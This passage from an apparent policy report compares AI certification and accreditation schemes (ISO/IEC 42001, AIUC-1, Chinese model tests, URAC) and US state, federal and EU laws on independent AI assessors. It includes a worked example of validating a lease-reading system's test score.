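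The same bill could cover the cost of computing, with the fund buying credits at the normal price. METR also needed access that money could not secure, because only OpenAI could provide the agents' records or allow its researchers to talk to it. A scheme would have to make that access a condition of certification and settle in advance what the developer may remove from the published result.

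## Certificates and accreditation already in use

Companies can already get several kinds of AI certificate. Most cover how a company manages AI or how well a product resists attack, while some Chinese certificates cover what a model can do.

| Scheme | Main subject | What the assessor examines | Who approves the assessor | Reported holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | A company's policies, records and risk controls | National accreditation bodies | Fieldguide, among others |
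| AIUC-1 | Safety and security of AI agents | The vendor's controls and the agent's response to hostile prompts | The startup AIUC, which owns the scheme | UiPath, Fieldguide |
| CESI and CAICT tests (China) | Ability, safety or service quality, depending on the test | Performance on set tasks, or the features of a platform | State-linked institutes run the tests themselves | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, 360, Autohome, China Unicom |
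| URAC (US health care) | Process | How an organisation develops or uses AI | URAC reviews applicants itself | About 10 organisations under contract at the end of 2025 |

### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 lists what a company should have in place to manage AI, such as a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Certification normally runs in three-year cycles, with a full audit at the start, a smaller one in each of the next two years, and another full audit before the certificate expires.

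Certifiers have to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. They also follow ISO/IEC 42006, released in July 2025, which adds rules for AI (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation body, NABCB, lists clauses from both standards in its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

An auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. One year of AI work is not much experience for judging an advanced model, but the auditor mainly judges whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. Members of an audit team can also pool their technical knowledge.

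The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under any name. This prevents certifiers from reviewing their own advice, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

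Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier also asks before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit adequately without it, the audit cannot take place until the client provides access.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and the company may not put the certification mark on a product. The vendor of the lease reader would probably be breaking the rules if it displayed the mark on the product's login screen. These restrictions address the confusion between company and product certificates that the Certification Working Group warned about, but many buyers will never read them.

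Certifiers can already get accreditation for this work in several countries. BSI, the British standards and certification company, reports that it is accredited by the American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies. Accreditation is less available for other kinds of AI assessment. *Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, a page published by the American body, ANAB, lists certifiers of management systems and of people, but no testing laboratories or product certifiers.

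### AIUC-1: hostile prompts every quarter

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the assessment includes attacks on the product.

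An approved audit firm reviews the vendor's controls once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit for the scheme, says auditors examine production code, configuration and logs. Zeltser cautions that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and effects on society.

Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* reports that the software company UiPath obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for several named products after more than 2,000 technical evaluations.

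Suppose an agent resisted all of 2,000 hostile prompts. If the prompts were an independent random sample of the attacks it will face, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.15%. But attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one finds a prompt that works, others can reuse it, so the agent may fail far more often in practice. The quarterly tests help because AIUC can add attacks that have appeared since the last round.

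A property firm would also learn little from the certificate about how often the lease reader gets the rent right. The reliability controls may reduce errors, but the firm would still need a measured success rate on leases like its own.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important weakness in the scheme and compares it to credit ratings paid for by bond issuers. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. That gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but outsiders still cannot tell whether it does.

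AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and which tools and data connections to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model version and tools the assessment covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Since June 2026, companies in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The mark makes certificates easier to find, but it is not an independent endorsement, because the Alliance contributes to the AIUC-1 standard.

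*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' association. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination in which licensed accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems. The AICPA is consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

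Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering a promising step but argues that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless assessors are competent and independent. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and was the first approved AIUC-1 auditor. The AICPA's involvement brings in an established profession, but it does not by itself make anyone responsible for checking AIUC's technical tests.

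### China's tests of large models

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is under the country's industry ministry. The first four models to pass its official assessment came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360, according to The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models*. The assessment covered how intelligent, general and safe the models were, so it dealt with ability more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 does.

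The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准化管理委员会) has since published a national standard for such tests, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025). For a text model, it lists 12 basic tasks, such as translation, summarising and commonsense reasoning, and five advanced ones, including mathematics and programming. The tester must use at least 200 items for each individual ability. The standard lists five parts of mathematics (arithmetic, algebra, geometry, everyday problems and statistics), so a test covering all of them would need at least 1,000 items.

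The tester runs the test three times and averages the results. This reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but a score based on 200 questions still has a margin of error of several percentage points.

The standard says a model should pass the basic tests before taking the advanced ones, but it doesn't set a pass mark or require a margin of error. Two laboratories could therefore follow it correctly and disagree about whether the same model had passed. To limit contamination, the standard requires a mixture of public and newly made questions, regularly updated, but leaves the proportions to the tester.

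For tasks such as summarising, people mark each answer from one to five overall and on eight qualities. One quality is harmfulness, which includes violence, discrimination and content that conflicts with China's "core socialist values". A foreign buyer interested only in the quality of summaries would need the separate marks, because political content could affect the overall mark.

CESI heads the list of organisations that drafted the standard. The list also includes companies from all four groups whose models passed its first assessment. There are good reasons to involve developers, who know a lot about testing models, but they also benefit if the tests suit their products. CESA's *13 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025) lists another industry standard, written specifically for organisations that test language models.

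The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another state-linked institute, runs more specialised tests. Its laboratory, CTTL, issued a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" for a model made by Autohome, a car information and sales platform. CTTL argued that existing benchmarks did not cover the needs of car buyers well enough, so it wrote its own test method, which covers general ability, knowledge of cars, work with different media, and security.

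This is probably the closest existing match to a capability certificate as defined here. An outside laboratory tested a named model for a particular use and declared that it met a numbered requirement. But the same laboratory, CTTL, wrote the requirement, ran the test and issued the certificate. To rely on the certificate, a buyer would also need to know the exact model version, pass mark, number of questions and expiry date.

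A certificate from March 2026 identifies the product more precisely, as version 2.0 of a China Unicom platform. *联通“元景MaaS平台”获“先进级”认证* (崔, 2026) reports that CAICT and CTTL gave the platform the highest grade under a numbered standard. The platform is a set of tools for building and running models, so the grade reflects how mature its services are in areas such as data preparation and model management, not how well any particular model answers questions.

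CAICT has also tested a cybersecurity model for the power industry on more than 20 abilities, including detecting malicious email and attacks on websites, according to GMT8 Press's *State Grid Nanrui Ruizhi Security Large Model passed the security large model* (2026). Buyers can relate a narrow test like this to their needs more easily than a single score for general intelligence.

CAICT's safety tests give a better idea of how often models do badly. In July 2025, it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". For 2026, it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates afterwards. But CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, so buyers can't always find out which models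 are high-risk.

### Health care

URAC, an American organisation that has accredited health-care programmes for 35 years, began accrediting AI programmes in September 2025, with one track for developers and another for users such as hospitals. Its "accreditation" is closer to what this report calls a management-system certificate, because URAC doesn't approve laboratories or certifiers. Its chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC assesses "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool".

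About 10 organisations had signed contracts by the end of 2025. Griffin said that organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation until regulators require it, and that regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it.

The Consumer Technology Association's standard for AI that makes health predictions includes tests before and during deployment, but developers declare for themselves that they comply. The association does not review their claims, so it doesn't know how widely they use the standard. The association also had to tighten an earlier standard for step counters after companies complained that it was too easy.

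The Coalition for Health AI once promoted a national network of laboratories to test health AI, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the coalition is no longer pursuing the plan.

### What accreditation requires

Accreditation bodies use different standards for different kinds of assessor.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Main requirement | What the assessor could say about the lease reader |
|---|---|---|---|
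| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competent staff, suitable methods and results with known uncertainty | It answered 92% of these questions correctly |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Impartial decisions based on evidence, with a reviewer who did not do the testing | This version meets the 90% requirement |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Trained auditors who do not advise the client | Its vendor manages AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires |
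| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Competent, impartial inspectors, who may use professional judgement | As installed at this firm, it appears suitable for the job |

A product certifier that relies on testing has to make sure that the testing meets the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, whether it runs the tests itself or uses another laboratory. It therefore has to consider whether the tests are good enough.

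Inspection may suit some AI agents better than laboratory testing, because repeatable tests of agents are hard to build. An inspector could examine how one company has set up an agent, try to make it fail, and give an expert opinion. Another inspector might reach a different opinion, so the result would be harder to compare than a test score.

### Checking the lease test

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate any method that it developed itself. Validation means showing that the method is fit for its intended use. To validate a test of the lease reader, a laboratory would have to produce roughly the following:

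1. A written requirement, for example that the test must measure how often the system correctly finds the rent, end date and break dates in typed English office leases.
2. Evidence that the sample of leases and questions represents the work described.
3. A comparison between the marking software and expert markers.
4. Results from repeated tests with small changes, such as different wording or another day, to see how much the score moves.
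5. If possible, results from a second laboratory using the same method.
6. A signed statement that the method is fit for this use, with its margin of error and limits.

The comparison with expert markers can decide whether a product passes. Suppose property lawyers check 1,100 answers to a separate set of practice questions and find 1,000 right and 100 wrong. The marking software rejects 10 of the right answers and accepts 20 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the lawyers on 97% of all the answers, but it accepts 20% of the wrong ones.

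But the errors don't cancel out. If p is the system's true success rate, r the share of right answers that the software rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the expected score is

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

Solving for p gives

p = (s − f) / (1 − r − f).

Here r is 1% and f is 20%. If the lease reader scores 92% on the real test, the corrected estimate is (0.92 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.20), or about 91.1%.

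The laboratory must also allow for uncertainty in r and f, because it estimated them from a limited number of answers. With 1,670 independent questions in the real test, the uncertainty has three sources.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choice of test questions | 0.8 |
| Estimate of how many wrong answers the software accepts | 0.4 |
| Estimate of how many right answers it rejects | 0.4 |
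| Combined (square root of the sum of squares) | 1.0 |

The 95% interval for the corrected score runs from about 89.1% to 93.1%. Its lower end is below 90%, so the lease reader would fail under a guard-band rule. Its uncorrected score of 92% would have passed without the correction. To pass with the correction, the system would need an uncorrected score of about 93%.

More test questions would reduce only the largest of these errors. To reduce the others, the lawyers would have to check more answers by hand. The laboratory could reuse their work for later tests until it changed the marking software or tested a new system whose mistakes the software was worse at recognising. It would then have to check the marking again.

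This requires a clear task and experts who agree on the right answers, but no new science. It would therefore be easier to do for a system that answers questions about leases than for an agent that negotiates them.

### Schemes for AI testers

Some approval schemes are designed specifically for firms that test AI. Singapore planned to open one in the third quarter of 2026 for firms that test generative AI applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The programme reviews a firm's finances, staffing and track record, and checks its testing methods against published guidance. Approval lasts 12 months.

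The foundation charges no fee, so it doesn't earn more by approving more firms. But it wants to build up a supply of testers and introduce them to customers, which could make it reluctant to reject many applicants. It also requires firms to commit to doing business in Singapore, which helps the local industry but doesn't show that they are competent.

According to the programme, approval means that a firm has shown it can test for certain risks, but does not guarantee that the systems it tests are safe. The firm's findings also do not cover later changes to those systems.

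CREST, an international non-profit organisation for cybersecurity companies, launched a scheme in August 2026 for firms that test the security of systems built on generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Its standard requires testers to consider the whole system, including instructions, data sources, memory and connected tools. This addresses the complaint that assessors examine the model and ignore the product around it.

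Applicants must also have CREST's existing accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or apply for it at the same time, so they need established security skills as well as knowledge of AI. CREST developed the scheme with its members, who sell these tests and can use the approval to win customers. Approval shows that a firm can look for security weaknesses, but the firm may not know how to measure how well a system reads leases.

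Both schemes could check competence more directly with a proficiency test. An organiser could build an AI application with known faults and see which ones each firm finds. A firm that found all 20 planted faults could still miss about 14% of faults of that kind, by the same calculation that leads to the rule of three. The organiser would also need new faults each time, or firms would learn what to look for.

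The UK government considered certifying the methods that firms use and accrediting the firms themselves, but chose to start with a profession of assessors. Under its plan, a consortium would first write a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills, and could later develop professional certification or a register.

The government judged that the market was not ready for the other two options. Firms often combine methods differently for each client, and certifying a method too early could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not. The government also worried about cost and delay. It cited an average of six months to a year for Common Criteria security certification, by which time an AI developer may have released several new versions.

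These are good reasons not to settle on methods too early, but qualified people can still use a bad test. The plan also included £11 million for new ways of assessing AI, which could help with the measurement problem if some of it goes to validating tests. BSI already offers a service that checks whether an AI system performs as intended by examining its algorithms, models and data. The government suggested that such methods could be certified later.

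### Do certified systems work better?

A list of certificate holders cannot show whether certification improves AI systems. Companies with good systems may be more likely to apply, so certified products could perform better even if the assessment changed nothing. A company might also fix serious faults while preparing for an assessment, so certification could have helped even if the assessor found little.

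A fair comparison would need a group of similar companies that all want a certificate. If the certifier could not assess them all at once, it could choose at random which to assess first and, over the following year, compare those companies with the ones still waiting. Both groups would have to report incidents in the same way, since certified companies might otherwise look worse just because they keep better records.

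The comparison would also have to be large. Suppose 10% of uncertified agents cause a serious incident each year and certification cuts this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 agents in each group, far more than URAC's first ten clients.

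## Laws and proposals for certifying bodies

Laws on AI mostly let developers assess their own systems. In a 2026 count of 136 provisions in twenty jurisdictions, 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed third-party assessment.

Several legislatures tried to change this in 2026, mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. The new state laws require the larger developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. An outside assessor could check whether a company followed its framework, judge whether the framework is good enough, or measure what the model can do. Legislators use "independent verification" for all three, but only measuring what the model can do would lead to a capability certificate.

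### California's designation and register

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert assessors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The governor also called on the federal government to adopt national rules, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

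SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), describes them as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Companies, universities and nonprofits can all apply.

Applicants have to name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so the agency approves an assessor and its testing plan together but does not write the tests. This leaves room for better methods, but two approved organisations could give the same system tests of very different difficulty. The law sets no common pass mark, so the developer of the lease reader could hire the one with the easier test.

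The agency must at least consider whether applicants can assess risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. A company still chooses its own IVO, which may charge it market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

SB 813 gives IVOs no right to see a developer's model or records, so an IVO's access will depend on its contracts. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings on any particular system.

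Developers do not have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO); *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. The clearest legal reason for a developer to use it is that a court may consider an audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have had the state publish "advanced safety standards". An analysis from the California State Assembly describes these as criteria for deciding whether a system substantially exceeds minimum requirements and achieves demonstrable outcomes for safety, efficacy, reliability and security. Efficacy and reliability are close to what a buyer of the lease reader wants to know. Legislators removed the standards on 24 August, and the Business Software Alliance (2026), a software trade association, welcomed the change.

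The register comes a year after the designation criteria. Under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must supply a short description of their services, any accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information but does not examine auditors or require experience, so registration is poor evidence of competence.

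Auditors may not assess their own work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months. The final rule bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

Under AB 1405, the client receives a signed report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. A capability certificate also needs to list what the certifier did not assess within its scope. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a buyer may see it only if the client shares it.

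Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Those rules require competence and independence, but an accounting licence does not show that its holder can test a language model.

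It is unclear how either law would apply to a laboratory that only measures how well the lease reader reads leases. The laboratory probably wouldn't have to register, because it wouldn't be checking compliance with state law. SB 813 defines an IVO as an auditor that conducts compliance audits, but also states that an IVO need not conduct them. The agency will have to resolve this before a laboratory that tests only ability can be sure it is eligible.

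### Illinois and its compulsory audits

Illinois went further in one respect by making audits compulsory. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 requires a yearly audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

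The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without reporting whether the tests were hard or how the model performed.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the audit report must identify material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state within 30 days.

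Illinois auditors thus get better access than California's IVOs, and the public learns more about their findings. But in Illinois the developer must find an auditor with demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety. The auditor must also be independent and have no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that supporters had failed to get an audit requirement into the earlier California and New York laws. A New York State Senate bill would add rules on third-party verifiers, which it describes as firms that a developer hires to check whether the developer follows its own framework.

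Virginia has only commissioned a study, through HB 797, which directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Two federal bills

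In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 112 would have the director of a federal AI standards centre license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain an IVO within a year, and again every six months.

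An applicant would submit its benchmarks and methods, as in California, and also explain how it would keep them up to date. The director could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models assessed achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

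That level is difficult to test for. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Its benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, so an assessor who estimates the chance at 1% would approve it and one who estimates 6% would not. Laboratory tests can show how often the model helps with an attack, but they can hardly establish how likely somebody is to attempt one and succeed. The rule also allows more risk from a model with larger expected benefits, which the developer has an incentive to overestimate.

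The draft's auditing provisions drew objections from industry. One critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". The draft would also have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, which would have left time for only four or five rounds of audits.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would move the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require an IVO only for "very large" frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines these as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. Companies in the tier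 below, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending, would need only a yearly independent audit of compliance.

The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. It could see unredacted records, talk to staff and inspect systems. It would also have to consider models that the developer uses only internally. It could hire specialists for part of the work, such as testing for biological risks, but would remain responsible for the whole report.

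The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether those actions were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If officials considered the redactions too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review them.

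Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would also have to report within seven days if new information or a change in the model invalidated an earlier finding that the developer was managing its risks acceptably. A certifier of abilities would need a similar duty. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the model.

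These are strong powers, but Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time of the events. Even an IVO with full access can read only the records that exist. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents ran into gaps in the data even though the company was cooperating.

Neither federal proposal was law when last reported. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), in a copy from early September, lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. One cosponsor wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

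### Notified bodies in Europe, and Dubai's Regulation 10

Under European Union product laws, national authorities designate "notified bodies", which assess products such as medical devices before sale. The EU AI Act of 2024 extends this arrangement to some high-risk AI systems. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which examines the provider's quality management and the AI system's technical documentation. The notified body can also examine the training and test data, run its own tests and, if other checks are not enough, ask for access to the model.

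The resulting certificate identifies the system, is valid for at most four or five years and can be withdrawn. Some changes to the system need the notified body's approval. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. A certificate can therefore support a claim about the system's ability, although the Act sets no general pass mark.

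Few types of AI system need such a certificate. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, may assess their own systems. The main exception is for providers of systems for biometric identification and similar uses, who need a notified body if they have not fully applied recognised standards. The lease reader probably doesn't count as high-risk. The EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

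General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect in August 2025 and which the Commission could enforce from a year later. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. For models with the most serious risks, signatories agree to use independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Those evaluators may well measure dangerous abilities, but the results go mainly to the regulator, and nobody issues a certificate.

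The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, instead addresses certification through data-protection law. Its Regulation 10 lets the data-protection commissioner set certification requirements for AI systems that process personal data in high-risk ways. The regulation's principles concern matters such as fairness, transparency and security, so a certified system might still perform its task poorly.

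### The designs side by side

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits assessors | A state agency | No licensing; the developer finds a qualified auditor | A federal Under Secretary | National authorities |
| Who chooses and pays | The company, if it wants an assessment | The developer | The developer | The provider |
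| What they assess | Risks, by methods the assessor proposes | Compliance with the rules on frameworks | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risks enough | Whether the system and the provider's quality management meet legal requirements |
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | All necessary materials, unredacted | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Documents and data, and the model if needed |
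| Who reads the result | No rule for reports on individual systems | State officials; the public in redacted form | Federal officials and participating states; the public in redacted form | The provider and authorities, with some details public |
| How approval is lost | Suspension or termination by the agency | No approval to lose | Revocation by the Under Secretary | Suspension or withdrawal by the authority |

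In all four designs, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this arrangement can badly distort results, and none of these laws or bills includes the random assignment and central payment that the experiment tested. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reports to Congress on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry, so its sponsors evidently see some danger.

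The threat of losing approval could partly offset this. Under SB 813, California's agency has to consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. PolicyRisk lists material misrepresentation and loss of independence as grounds for revocation under the federal bill. A careful and honest assessor might therefore keep its licence even if its tests had become too easy.

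The June draft was stricter on this point. It required the director to revoke an IVO's licence if technological change made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. Revoking licences for obsolete methods would suit a field where a hard benchmark can become too easy within fourteen months.

Judging assessors by their results is harder when failures are rare. Suppose a lenient IVO approves three developers for three years, and each has a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that nothing happens is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so the IVO would probably keep a clean record despite approving dangerous models. A regulator could learn more by having another laboratory repeat some of the IVO's tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

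### Proposals from researchers and companies

The federal bills resemble the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes.

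Licensed regulators might compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would monitor outcomes and withdraw licences from regulators that failed. This works best for outcomes that officials can measure often, such as the error rate of a medical tool. It works less well for catastrophes, for the reason in the example above. California has adopted only part of the idea. It will approve assessors, but it doesn't set a required outcome or make companies hire an assessor.

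*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) focuses more on how thoroughly auditors investigate. It proposes four assurance levels, each giving more confidence in the findings than the one below. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would use non-public information to examine the whole company, including its security and internal use of models. A higher level means the auditor had better evidence, not that the model is safer or more capable, and a company's advertising could easily blur this distinction.

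A testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings that buyers can compare, would be closer to a capability certifier. It could buy ordinary customer access to the lease reader and its competitors, give them the same hidden questions and publish every score. Developers could not shop for a lenient tester or suppress a bad result. But the body could not use a customer account to test what a model can do with its safeguards off, so it would still need the developer's cooperation to check claims that a model cannot do something.

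Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a proposal for legislation on frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would combine mandatory risk assessments and outside testing with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could see models long before release, but they would need safeguards against becoming too dependent on that company.

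The White House accord of September 2026 is also a commitment, not a law. It does not specify who would qualify as an assessor, so it does not by itself ensure that an assessment would be independent or competent.

### Capability or compliance?

Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts to break into a test copy of a bank's software. Its developer has committed, in its framework, to run this test and to block customers' requests for such attacks. An assessor could certify very different conclusions about this model, depending on how the certification scheme is designed.

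| Design | A possible conclusion | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Audit under Illinois SB 315 | The developer ran the test and installed the safeguards it had promised | Compliance |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The safeguards reduce the risk of such attacks to an acceptable level | Adequacy of risk management |
| External evaluator under the EU code | The model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts, as reported to the regulator | Capability, without a certificate |
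| IVO under California SB 813 | Any of these, depending on the methods the state approves | Not yet settled |
| Body modelled on Euro NCAP | The model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts, a worse result than its competitors' | Capability |

A FRONTIER Act report would probably contain evidence about the model's abilities, because nobody can judge safeguards without knowing what they guard against. But the signed conclusion would concern the safeguards, and the developer could redact the test results for security reasons, so an insurer or buyer might never see the 12%.

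Ordinary buyers would gain even less from most of these laws. Illinois and the federal bills cover only frontier developers and mainly address catastrophic risks. The property firm could learn that the company behind its underlying model takes precautions against cyberattacks, but not how well its lease reader works. In the United States, California's IVOs are therefore the most likely source of an officially recognised claim about ordinary abilities, if the agency accepts applicants who measure them.

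### Is it too early to approve assessors?

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It mainly argues that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an assessor should examine. If the state approves organizations before assessment methods have matured, it could favor particular benchmarks and create an expectation that companies need a state-approved assessor even where another safeguard would be better.

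Many of these companies sell products that assessors would examine, so they have an interest in delay. Their objection still has some merit for products like the lease reader, which have no agreed test. It is weaker for frontier developers, because Illinois has already decided that they need audits. The first audits are due starting on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, and auditors will do them whether or not any state has checked their competence.

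The Alliance also argues that SB 813 sets too low a standard for applicants. It does not require minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods, yet a state designation could impress customers and courts. This is the stronger objection, because it applies even if California is right to act now.

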